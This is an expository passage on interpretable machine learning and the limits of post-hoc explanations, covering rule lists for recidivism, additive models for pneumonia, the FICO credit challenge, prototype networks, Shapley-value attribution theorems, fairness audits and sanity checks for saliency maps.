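Here the error is the share of training cases that the list misclassifies, K is the number of rules, and λ is the penalty for each rule.

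Suppose a list of three rules is wrong about 340 of 1,000 defendants, and a fourth rule would correct eight of those mistakes. With λ = 0.01, the two lists score

- three rules: R = 0.340 + 0.01 × 3 = 0.370
- four rules: R = 0.332 + 0.01 × 4 = 0.372

so CORELS keeps the shorter list. An extra rule has to correct more than ten mistakes per thousand defendants to pay for itself. With λ = 0.005, the value Angelino and colleagues used for the COMPAS data, it only has to correct more than five, and the longer list wins by 0.352 to 0.355. The algorithm can't choose λ. Somebody has to decide how much accuracy a shorter list is worth.

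Checking every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS rules out whole families of lists at once. Once a rule applies to a defendant, later rules can't change the prediction, even if it is wrong. Suppose the best list so far scores 0.355, and another list starts with two rules that already misclassify 350 defendants. Every list with that start scores at least 0.350 + 0.005 × 2 = 0.360, so CORELS skips them all. On datasets with hundreds of candidate rules, it usually found the best list in seconds and proved it was the best within about ten minutes. The proof applies only to the training data and the candidate rules, so a different kind of model could still do better.

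This is a typical list for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend within two years:

1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offenses, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offenses, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

Angelino and colleagues divided the data into ten parts and used each part to test a list that CORELS had learned from the other nine. The lists were right 66.5 percent of the time on average, and COMPAS was right 66.0 percent of the time. Both figures varied by almost two percentage points from one part to the next, so the two were about equally accurate. None of eight other algorithms, some of them black boxes, was more accurate by a statistically significant margin.

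The comparison was slightly unfair to COMPAS. CORELS had learned from defendants in the same county, whereas equivant sells COMPAS nationwide. The researchers also followed ProPublica in counting any medium or high score as a "yes", which discards the difference between a 5 and a 10. A judge may want to know that difference, which a yes-or-no list can't show but other simple models can. Rudin gives the example of a five-item point score, fitted by another algorithm, whose risk estimates range from 11.9 to 95.3 percent.

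The rule lists were no fairer than COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. Both wrongly flagged black defendants much more often than white ones, even though CORELS never produced a rule that used race when race was among its inputs. Angelino and colleagues suggest that age and criminal history explain the gap, since black defendants in the data were younger and had 4.4 past crimes on average, against 2.6 for white defendants. People can still object to a model that counts past crimes this way, but with a rule list they can see how it does so.

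### Additive models for pneumonia

A generalized additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

g(expected outcome) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

The function g puts the outcome on a suitable scale, and β₀ is a starting value. If every curve is a straight line, the model is an ordinary linear or logistic regression. The invented lender in the loan example took off six points for each missed payment, but an additive model could take off two for the first and fifteen for the second. People can still read the model one graph at a time.

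In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues applied such models to the pneumonia problem that Lipton later cited. Their records covered 14,199 patients, about 11 percent of whom had died. They also tried to predict which patients would return to the hospital within 30 days. One version of their model added graphs for a few pairs of features, such as age and cancer.

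The performance measure was AUC. For the pneumonia data, this is the chance that a model assigns a higher predicted risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
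| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest (averages many decision trees) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (adds up many small trees) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The additive models matched or beat the black boxes in the table. The table doesn't include neural networks, but in the 1990s researchers tried one on the same pneumonia data, and it beat logistic regression by about 0.02, which would put it roughly level with the additive models. On a second pneumonia dataset, their network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, so anyone who had only those two models to choose from faced a real trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

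The researchers nevertheless rejected the network. A separate system that learned readable rules had linked asthma to a lower risk of dying, because patients with asthma received intensive care, and the researchers were sure that the network had learned this too. They knew several ways to correct the network for asthma, but they worried that it might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed, perhaps about pregnant women. They went ahead with logistic regression, where they could change the weight on asthma.

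Caruana and colleagues' additive model learned the same pattern, but displays it in a graph that a doctor can redraw or delete. Other graphs showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that early or aggressive care explained these results too. The graphs don't show whether that explanation is right, so someone who knows medicine has to look through all 56 and investigate the odd ones.

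### The FICO challenge

The credit-scoring company FICO ran a public competition in explainable machine learning in 2018. It supplied about 10,000 applications for home equity credit lines, each with 23 features. Entrants had to predict whether each applicant would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within the next two years. According to Rudin, the instructions were to create a black box and explain it afterwards. FICO's announcement of the winners describes the task more neutrally, as building models that were both accurate and explainable.

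A team from Duke and other universities, including Rudin, entered an interpretable model. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, describe how it works. It splits each feature at a few thresholds and gives points for each one. One feature is a summary of the applicant's credit record, where lower is worse:

| Summary of credit record | Points |
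|---|---|
| Below 64 | +0.782 |
| Below 71 | +0.748 |
| Below 76 | +0.595 |
| Below 81 | +0.768 |
| Any recorded value | −1.094 |

An applicant with a value of 33 meets every condition and gets 1.799 points, while an applicant with 73 gets 0.269. The model sorts the features into ten groups, such as length of credit history, turns each group's points into a probability of default, and combines the ten probabilities into one. The team also required that predicted risk never fall when a known risk factor gets worse. An ordinary black box might break that rule and count a longer credit history against an applicant, which the lender would then have to explain to her.

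Chen and colleagues compared the model with others, including XGBoost, a popular form of boosted trees. They tested the other models both on the original features and on the features split at thresholds.

| Model | Accuracy, original features | Accuracy, split features | AUC, split features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duke's two-layer model | not applicable | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| XGBoost | 70.9% | 73.2% | 0.800 |
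| Two-layer neural network | 68.4% | 73.1% | 0.800 |
| Logistic regression | 69.9% | 73.1% | 0.801 |

The differences in the last two columns are small compared with the variation between test sets, so the models tie again. Splitting the features mattered more than the choice of model. The team's original paper, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), claimed that most algorithms perform almost equally well when every feature is itself interpretable, perhaps after a little preparation. The table fits that claim. But XGBoost can find thresholds by itself, so its large improvement when the researchers supplied them suggests that it may not have been at its best on the original features.

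FICO awarded the competition's first prize for the explanations that proved most useful to a data scientist, taking into account how long they took to read, rather than for accuracy. A team from IBM won it, and the Duke team won a separate recognition award.

### Birds, and what counts as similar

Images are a harder test, since a single pixel means nothing to a reader. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes ProtoPNet, the bird classifier that Rudin recommended, which identifies 200 species. An ordinary neural network first turns the photograph into a seven-by-seven grid of patches, each described by a list of numbers. ProtoPNet compares every patch with ten learned examples per species, called prototypes, which are patches from training photographs. The closer the two lists of numbers, the higher the similarity score. ProtoPNet multiplies the best score for each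 prototype by a weight and adds up the results for each species. In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head scored 6.499 against a prototype of a woodpecker's head, and the wing scored 4.392 against a prototype of a wing.

Chen, Li and colleagues compared ProtoPNet versions of six networks with the ordinary versions. ProtoPNet was more accurate in two cases, by up to 2.9 percentage points, and less accurate in four, by up to 3.5. Combining three ProtoPNets gave 84.8 percent accuracy, close to that of some of the best black-box models of the time. The combined model still sums similarity scores, but with ten prototypes per species in each network, the sum can involve 6,000 prototypes, more than most people would check.

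Later versions did better. In *This Looks Better than That* (2024), an improved ProtoPNet beat the ordinary network in four of six cases on uncropped photographs. The largest gain was from 78.7 to 86.4 percent, and the largest loss was from 78.2 to 75.5 percent.

The more serious objection is about interpretability. "This head looks like that head" is a good explanation only if the parts the network scores as similar also look similar to the reader. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed two ways this can fail. In the first experiment, the researchers altered photographs too slightly for people to notice. ProtoPNet still classified the species correctly, but it matched the prototype of a bird's head to the bird's stomach with a very high similarity score.

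In the second experiment, the researchers saved the training photographs of half the species as heavily compressed JPEG files, a difference that could arise without any attack if the pictures came from different sources. ProtoPNet learned to use the traces of compression. When the researchers gave it uncompressed versions of test photographs, which look almost the same to people, the similarity scores dropped sharply. A user would have seen one head matched to another, with no sign that compression had affected the match.

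Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that small alterations can fool ordinary networks too. They call their paper a plea for caution and report that extra training made ProtoPNet more robust but less accurate. They also point out that people easily notice a head matched to a stomach, but would find a similar mistake in a medical scan much harder to spot. In *Deformable ProtoPNet* (2021), a more flexible version, ProtoPNet's developers also found prototypes matched to parts of a picture that meant something different.

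### The Rashomon set

Ties like those in the Broward and FICO data need explaining, because a neural network can represent far more patterns than a list of three rules. Rudin's explanation relies on the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose error is within a chosen margin of the lowest error. If the best model is wrong 33 percent of the time and the margin is one percentage point, the set includes every model that is wrong no more than 34 percent of the time. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

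*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) explains why a large set of accurate models, called a Rashomon set, should contain a simple one. Suppose that distance measures how different two models are, and that every possible model is within a certain distance of a simple model. If the Rashomon set includes every model within that distance of one of its members, it must include a simple model. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) concludes that a large Rashomon set and a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity don't generally occur together.

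The argument that a large Rashomon set (the set of models with nearly the best accuracy) contains a simple model depends on more than the set's size. The set must also be wide enough in every direction, and simple models must be close enough together that one falls inside it. Simple models become rarer as the definition of "simple" gets stricter. Rudin's illustration uses polynomials, where a simpler model is one of lower degree, but a judge may still be unable to read a lower-degree polynomial. As practical evidence that Rashomon sets are large, Rudin notes that different algorithms often perform alike. This is suggestive, but they could also perform alike because they all miss the same pattern.

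Rudin thinks large Rashomon sets come from noise, meaning that chance or unrecorded facts partly determine the outcome. Her explanation fits the two ties well. The best models were right about only two-thirds of the defendants and three-quarters of the borrowers, so there was probably little extra pattern for a complicated model to find. Her explanation also suggests that simple models should do worse on problems where the outcome depends on the features in a complicated but regular way.

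### Larger gaps and newer designs

On some datasets, black-box models score substantially higher than interpretable ones. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets by macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both false alarms and misses and gives every category equal weight. On four of them, a decision tree or logistic regression came within 0.04 of XGBoost, a black-box model. On another, XGBoost scored 0.942, the decision tree 0.844 and logistic regression 0.476. Rudin's proposed ban on black boxes would not apply in that case unless somebody found a better interpretable model.

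The paper's own candidate is a neural network paired with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates the first one's internal features into parts meant to be easier to interpret. The model scored 0.878 on that dataset, closing only about a third of the gap, but it nearly matched XGBoost on most of the others. Its developers class it as fully interpretable, though a loan officer might not be able to follow it.

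A larger benchmark, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. The most accurate at predicting quantities were symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, and a descendant of Caruana's additive models. Methods that strongly favor small models took much longer to train. These results are useful for choosing among interpretable methods, but less useful for deciding whether to use one at all.

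Other researchers have started adding readable parts to tabular foundation models. These resemble language models in that they are trained in advance on many tables, then use the labeled rows of a new table to predict the missing labels. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) replaces the last stage of such a model with a weighted average of the outcomes in known cases. If three past borrowers get weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first and third defaulted, the predicted risk is 0.7. Across 55 datasets, this version was right 82.88 percent of the time, within 0.2 percent of the original.

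The model does use these weights in its calculation, but they depend on how similar a neural network rates the borrowers. ProtoPNet has the same problem, and it may be worse for loan records because there is no picture in which a reader could spot a bad match, such as a head matched to a stomach.

### What a fixed dataset leaves out

All these comparisons test models on cases from the same source as the training data, so learning the data's mistakes can raise a model's score. A doctor who corrected the asthma graph would probably lower the model's AUC while making it safer for deciding whom to admit.

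Interpretable models can also reveal faults that do not show up in a score. Caruana and colleagues noticed that their graph for heart rate was oddly flat between 40 and 120, and found that the data contained no values in that range. Whoever recorded the data had entered zero for the 91 percent of patients whose heart rate was normal or unmeasured.

The choice of score also matters. Angelino and colleagues also used CORELS to predict whether New York police would find a weapon on someone they frisked or searched. Police found one in only 3.3 percent of cases, so a model that always predicted "no weapon" would be 96.7 percent accurate but would find no weapons. The researchers therefore compared how many weapons each model would find and how many people it would wrongly flag. They warn that CORELS does not account for the costs of different mistakes or identify causes, so its rule lists should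 not determine policy.

Benchmarks also don't measure what happens once people use a model, including whether they understand it or fill in the form correctly. Transparency alone doesn't prevent clerical errors. The Public Safety Assessment, a published risk score with only nine factors, led to a lawsuit after miscalculations in serious criminal cases.

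## Mathematical limits on feature attribution

There is no correct explanation to check others against, but SHAP seemed to get around this problem. Its supporters could cite a theorem showing that only one way of dividing credit among features meets a few reasonable conditions. The scores therefore looked right by construction, but critics responded with mathematical arguments of their own.

### The Shapley value

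For a model with n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. In SHAP, v(S) is the model's expected prediction for a person when we know only their features in S. The second bracket is the change in that expectation when we also learn feature i. The first bracket weights this change by the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

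Only the Shapley value has all four of the following properties. The scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. Features that always contribute equally get equal scores. A feature that never changes the value function v gets a score of zero. If two value functions are added together, each feature's score for the sum is the sum of its scores for the two functions.

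But the theorem assumes v is already defined. A model that needs two inputs can't make a prediction from one, so the missing input needs a substitute.

### Two ways to fill in a missing feature

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows how much this matters with the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which ignores x₂. In the data, the two features are always equal, and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The task is to explain why the prediction for (1, 1) is 1 when the average prediction is 0.5.

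We can fill in a missing feature by drawing it from the whole population, independently of the feature we know, or by inferring it from that feature.

| What we know | Expected prediction, independent filling | Expected prediction, inference |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

If we learn x₁ first, it gets the whole 0.5 under either method. If we learn x₂ first, it gets nothing with independent filling but the whole 0.5 with inference, because x₂ = 1 implies that x₁ = 1. Averaged over the two orders, independent filling gives x₁ a score of 0.5 and x₂ a score of 0. Inference gives each feature 0.25, so x₂ gets half the credit even though the model ignores it.

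Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by inferring missing features from the known ones, but this was hard to compute, so they approximated it by filling in missing features independently of the known ones. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) concluded that the uniqueness theorem therefore does not single out one attribution method, since each choice of the value function v has its own unique Shapley values. They trained a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of the ten available features, and the inference method gave nonzero scores to the other seven.

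*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) called the choice a "catch-22". Inferring the unknown features from the known ones requires a model of how the features relate to each other, for every combination of known features. With 20 features there are more than a million combinations. The scores also depend on which features someone decides to count. Suppose a lender approves only people who have both a steady job and a good income, and that half the population has each, independently. For an applicant with both, the job and the income each score 0.375. If the lender adds a second column recording the same income, inference gives the job 0.417 and each income column 0.167. The lender's decisions are the same, but the job now scores two and a half times as high as either income column. If one column were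 a protected characteristic and the other its perfect proxy, two fairness audits of the same model could report different numbers depending on whether they counted both columns.

Independent filling avoids this problem but requires predictions for combinations of feature values that never occur, such as x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 in the table. A complicated model has learned nothing about such combinations, so its predictions for them may be arbitrary, and those predictions affect the explanations of ordinary cases. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues exploited this weakness to hide a model's discrimination.

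Kumar and colleagues also objected to the rule that scores must add up across value functions, which suits models that are themselves sums. If a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, every feature gets the same score regardless of its value. For example, if two such features have values of 100 and 0.01, the model predicts 1 and each feature gets a score of 0.5.

### True to the model or true to the data

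Supporters of SHAP disagreed about which version to defend. Janzing and colleagues supported independent filling. They argued that an explanation should describe what happens when someone sets an input to a given value, and that doing so leaves the other inputs unchanged, even if the corresponding facts are closely related in the world. On this view, the feature that the model ignores should receive an attribution of zero.

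Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) defended inference in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. The tiny model illustrates their argument. Replacing f = x₁ with f = x₂ leaves every prediction about a real case unchanged, but independent filling moves all the credit from x₁ to x₂. Inference gives 0.25 and 0.25 for both models. Frye and colleagues demonstrated a similar effect on census data. They trained a network to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then adjusted it to reduce its dependence on sex. Under independent filling, the score for sex fell to zero, yet the adjusted network made the same prediction as the original in 98.5 percent of cases. Under inference, the two networks got similar explanations.

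Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee replied to Kumar and colleagues in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that both versions are right, but for different purposes. A borrower who has been refused a loan wants to understand the bank's model, so independent filling is appropriate. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response wants to understand the world beyond the model, and may want to spread credit over genes that vary together.

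They tested this on two datasets. For loans, they took each applicant's features in order of their scores and replaced them one by one with the average. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when the scores came from independent filling. But their model was linear, and for a linear model a feature's score under independent filling is exactly how much the prediction drops when that feature is replaced with its average, so the test was almost bound to favor independent filling. For leukemia patients, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and inference found more of the 40. Keeping independent filling also worked if they trained a kind of linear model that itself spreads weight over related genes.

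This reply answers the charge that the two versions make Shapley values useless, but it gives up the idea that the mathematics determines the correct scores. It also creates a problem for fairness audits, because a proxy for race may get no credit under one version, while race may get credit under the other even if the model never uses it. Rudin saw much the same confusion in ProPublica's regression. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third version that separates direct from indirect effects, but it requires causal knowledge about the features. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice of version a source of controversy.

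### No better than guessing

A positive score does not necessarily mean that increasing the feature would raise the prediction, though people often read it that way. Kumar and colleagues give the counterexample f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average prediction is 0. At x = 1 the prediction is 2, so x gets a score of +2, but the curve peaks there and any change in x lowers the prediction.

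Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, formally published in 2024, proved that this problem is general. They imagine a user who has only the scores and must choose between two hypotheses about the model near a particular case, for instance that more income raises the chance of a loan or that it lowers it. Specificity is the probability that the user keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both refer to the worst case, meaning the model on which the user does worst. Someone who flips a coin gets 0.5 for each, and someone who always rejects the first hypothesis gets 0 and 1. The theorem states that, however the user interprets the scores,

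sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

so the user has no guarantee of doing better than these guessers.

The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a reference input, such as a black image, to the real input.

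The result also depends on two assumptions. First, the baseline must include some values outside the neighborhood the user is asking about. Second, for each behavior under consideration inside the neighborhood, the possible models must include one that behaves that way there and is piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough to meet the second assumption.

The proof works by adjusting the model far from the case in question. Suppose approval depends only on income, and two models both give an applicant a 60 percent chance. Near her income, one model's curve rises and the other's falls. Far from it, we can bend each curve until its average over all customers is 40 percent. Completeness then forces income's score to be 0.2 in both models, so she can't tell from the score whether a raise would help.

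These limits don't apply to simple models. In the refused-loan example, the size of the loan had a score of +2 even though asking for less would have helped. But a reader who knew that the lender's formula was linear, and that the woman had asked for $2,000 less than average, could work out that each extra $1,000 lowered the formula's output by one point. No such correction works for a model whose slope can change anywhere.

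### Worst cases and trained networks

SHAP's defenders can fairly object that it measures how a prediction differs from the average and was never meant to predict what changing a feature would do, but people use it for that anyway. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival comparison.

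A more serious objection is that the theorem covers only the worst case. It proves that every way of reading the scores fails on some pair of models, but not that ordinary training often produces such models. Training might favor functions whose behavior far away is a good guide to their behavior nearby. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied averages. In one family of very simple curves with a randomly chosen coefficient, the sign of the score gave the wrong direction of change at least a quarter of the time.

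They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used attribution methods to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output more, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They checked the predictions by changing the feature and running the network again. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but all the methods were close to guessing on images. The image experiments tested single pixels, which is a harsh test because users care about larger regions. Still, the experiments are better evidence about models in use than the theorem is, and they support the same conclusion.

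Gradients have an advantage here because they directly measure the effect of a tiny change. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users first decide what they want to know, then test it by changing the input and looking at the output. SHAP also runs the model many times, but it averages the results over cases that may be irrelevant to the question.

Someone can test whether a model depends on a feature by trying random values of it near the original. Any change in the output proves that it does. If each try has at least a 20 percent chance of revealing the dependence, eleven tries will find it more than nine times out of ten. This guarantee requires a limit on how steeply the output can change, since otherwise the tries could miss a narrow spike. The test also takes many more runs when features have to change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 for a watermark of ten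 pixels. Two runs are enough for one yes-or-no answer on a form, which is in effect how the prisoner's COMPAS score was tested when it fell from 8 to 1.

### Newer theorems

In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva show that SHAP can mislead even on a model with two independent yes-or-no features. The model returns 1 whenever x₁ is 1. When x₁ is 0, it returns −0.5 if x₂ is 0 and 1.5 if x₂ is 1. At (1, 1), x₁ alone guarantees the prediction, but SHAP gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 0.25. Learning x₁ raises the expected prediction by 0.25 if x₂ is still unknown and lowers it by 0.25 if x₂ is already known, so the two effects average to 0. Létoffé and colleagues want to keep Shapley values but change the value function v so that it reflects which features are enough to fix the prediction.

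Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, examine how feature rankings change when a developer retrains a model. If two features are nearly interchangeable, one training run may rely mostly on one of them and the next run on the other. A ranking that describes each model correctly must then change between runs unless it leaves some features tied. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging SHAP scores over 25 or more models. The average helps a researcher who wants to know which features matter in general, but a borrower who was refused a loan wants to know about the specific model the lender used, which the average may describe badly.

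The broadest result applies to gradients and counterfactuals too. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) start with all the models that would make the same prediction in a given case, then keep only those that would also get the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if this smaller set is less complex than the first, measuring complexity by how well a set's members can fit random noise. SHAP is informative about shallow decision trees, but not about trees whose depth is unrestricted. Gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative about smooth functions in general, but become informative if the developer also guarantees limits on how sharply the model can change.

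This is a demanding standard. An applicant who learns that $400 more income would have got her the loan has the answer she wanted, even if it rules out few models of how the lender treats everyone else. The result matters more to a regulator who wants to infer a lender's general behavior from individual explanations.

### Certifying a fair procedure from outside

Regulators may also want to know whether a model reaches its decisions fairly. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, claim that no post-hoc method that uses only inputs and outputs can certify this. They call explanations fair if people who are alike in every relevant respect get the same distribution of explanations, whatever their protected group. They assert that such a method will give identical explanations for some fair model and some unfair model.

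The proof, which is only a sketch, uses a model that treats real people unfairly but behaves fairly on the auditor's queries. The auditor sees the same outputs a fair model would give, and so produces the same explanations.

The definition is poorly suited to this argument because it bases fairness on the explanations themselves. In the proof, both models have the same explanation for every query, so on those queries both must be fair or both unfair. The claim makes sense only if fairness depends on something else, such as which facts the model actually uses.

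The proof also needs queries that differ from real cases. If the auditor submits real applications through the ordinary channel, a model cannot treat them differently, but the auditor then faces the problem of the tiny model. Suppose x₁ is race and x₂ is a neighborhood code that always matches it. A model that uses race and a model that uses the neighborhood code give the same result for each real person, so the auditor can tell the models apart only by testing an invented person whose values don't match. A dishonest developer can program the model to handle such invented people differently.

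Popoola and Sheppard are right that passing such an audit doesn't guarantee that a model is fair, at least if the developer may be dishonest. But they go too far in presenting this as a limit that holds whatever the auditor assumes. An audit can still catch an unfair model. If two applications differ only in race and get different answers, that is strong evidence of unfairness, even if other unfair models might pass.

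Fair outcomes are easier to test than fair procedures. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) describes a statistical test that queries a deployed classifier until there is enough evidence to decide whether a gap between two groups exceeds a set tolerance. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) describes a similar method for language models, which calculates a range for the size of the gap. Both methods depend on the model treating the auditor's cases like any others, but the auditor doesn't have to identify which features the model used.

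## Computer tests of saliency maps and attention weights

An explanation of a trained network should change if someone erases what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this and found that some popular saliency maps hardly changed. The test doesn't require knowing the correct explanation, and other researchers soon used, disputed and adapted it.

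### How the maps differ

Each map in the experiment scores pixels for a given class, such as "junco", a kind of bird. S is the network's score for that class, and x is the value of a pixel.

| Map | Score for the pixel |
|---|---|
| Gradient | ∂S/∂x, how fast S changes when the pixel changes slightly |
| Gradient times input | x · ∂S/∂x |
| Integrated Gradients | (x − x̄) times the average gradient on a straight path from a reference image x̄, usually black, to the real one |
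| Guided Backpropagation | Like the gradient, but with negative values set to zero at every ReLU on the way back through the network |
| GradCAM | A coarse heat map from the last convolutional layer, which weights that layer's feature detectors by their average gradient |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM times Guided Backpropagation |

A ReLU is a unit that passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. People liked Guided Backpropagation largely because it discards negative values, which makes its pictures much cleaner than the gradient's.

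### Randomizing the network

Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of Inception v3, an image classifier, with random numbers in 17 steps, starting at the output and working toward the image. They redrew the saliency maps after each step. They also randomized single layers while leaving the rest unchanged.

In their other test, they shuffled the labels of a set of training images and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95 percent of the wrong labels. Such a network hasn't learned what distinguishes a 7 from other digits, and it can only guess on new images. If a saliency map of a CT scan looks the same after the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map can't explain what connects the scan to the diagnosis.

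To compare two maps, the researchers used several measures, including Spearman's rank correlation. It ranks the pixels in each map by score and calculates

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of pixels and d is the difference between a pixel's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones give about 0 and reversed ones give −1. Here is an invented map with four pixels:

| Pixel | Trained network | Randomized network |
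|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | +4 |
| B | −3 | +3 |
| C | +2 | −2 |
| D | −1 | −1 |

With the signs included, the correlation is 0.2. But many saliency maps show only the size of each score, and without the signs the two columns are identical, so the correlation is 1.

The gradient and GradCAM maps passed because they changed substantially as more of the network's weights were randomized. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps stayed the same however much of the network was random. For example, Guided Backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps of a child's X-ray for a network trained to estimate age from bones and for one with random weights. That map would not help a developer find a fault in what the trained network had learned.

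For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on the measure. The correlation of signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the correlation of absolute scores stayed high, and the outline of the bird remained visible through many more steps. Both methods multiply gradients by the image, so even a random gradient produces a map shaped like the image. The effect is especially strong for handwritten digits on a black background, because every background pixel is zero and therefore gets a score of zero.

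Some maps also looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, an image-processing routine that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained model. Adebayo and colleagues showed how this can happen in a network with a single random convolutional filter. The gradient at a pixel depends on which units around it are active. In a patch of plain sky, the same units are active everywhere, so the gradient is uniform, but at the edge of a wing the pattern of active units changes and the edge shows up on the map.

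### Shifted inputs and unstable explanations

A method can also fail if its explanation changes when the model's behavior does not. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, added a constant to every input and adjusted the network to cancel it out.

Suppose a unit computes 2x + 1 and the pixel value x is 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. The result is 2. Someone then recodes the pixels on a scale from −1 to 0, so the same pixel becomes −0.5, and changes the unit to 2x + 3. The result and the gradient are both still 2, but gradient times input changes from +1 to −1.

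On handwritten digits, the gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed this test, but gradient times input failed. Integrated Gradients passed with a black reference image, because the value for black changes with the recoding, but failed with a reference of all zeros. It failed with both references when the shift varied across the image in a checkered pattern. Kindermans and colleagues also designed a shift to make a hand-drawn cat appear in the map, an early example of deliberate manipulation.

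Defenders of these methods can answer that such a score always compares the input with some reference, and that recoding the pixels changed the comparison. That is fair, but it means readers of the map need to know what the reference was.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, left the model alone and changed the input very slightly. They measured instability as

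L(x) = max ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

where E is the explanation and the maximum covers inputs x′ close to x. In their most vivid example, a network identified a photograph of a bull mastiff with probability 0.7308. After a change too small for most people to notice, the probability was 0.7307, but the gradient map looked remarkably different. LIME did worst on handwritten digits, because it scores whole patches of an image and a little noise can redraw the patches. LIME is also random by design. As *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) points out, it generates a new set of altered copies on every run, so two runs on the same input can disagree.

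Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola thought the purpose of an explanation determines whether it should be stable when the model isn't. A developer tracing a bug wants to see the model's erratic reactions to background noise, while someone trying to understand the subject matter wants only the features that matter consistently. A method can also achieve perfect stability trivially, by giving the same explanation for every input.

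*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proved that SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, can't have an instability greater than G/(2σ), where G is the model's largest gradient and σ is the amount of noise. The same limit holds for a version of LIME. Doubling the noise halves the limit, but the explanation then describes a wider range of cases around the original. A borrower, for example, may care only about cases very similar to her own.

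### Removing the important pixels

A saliency map can be tested by deleting the pixels it marks as important, which should lower the classifier's accuracy. But deleting pixels at random lowers accuracy too. When Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in each image with a constant color, the accuracy of a standard network fell from 76.68 percent to 0.5 percent. A new network trained on similarly altered images reached 63.53 percent, so much of the drop came from the images being unlike those the first network was trained on.

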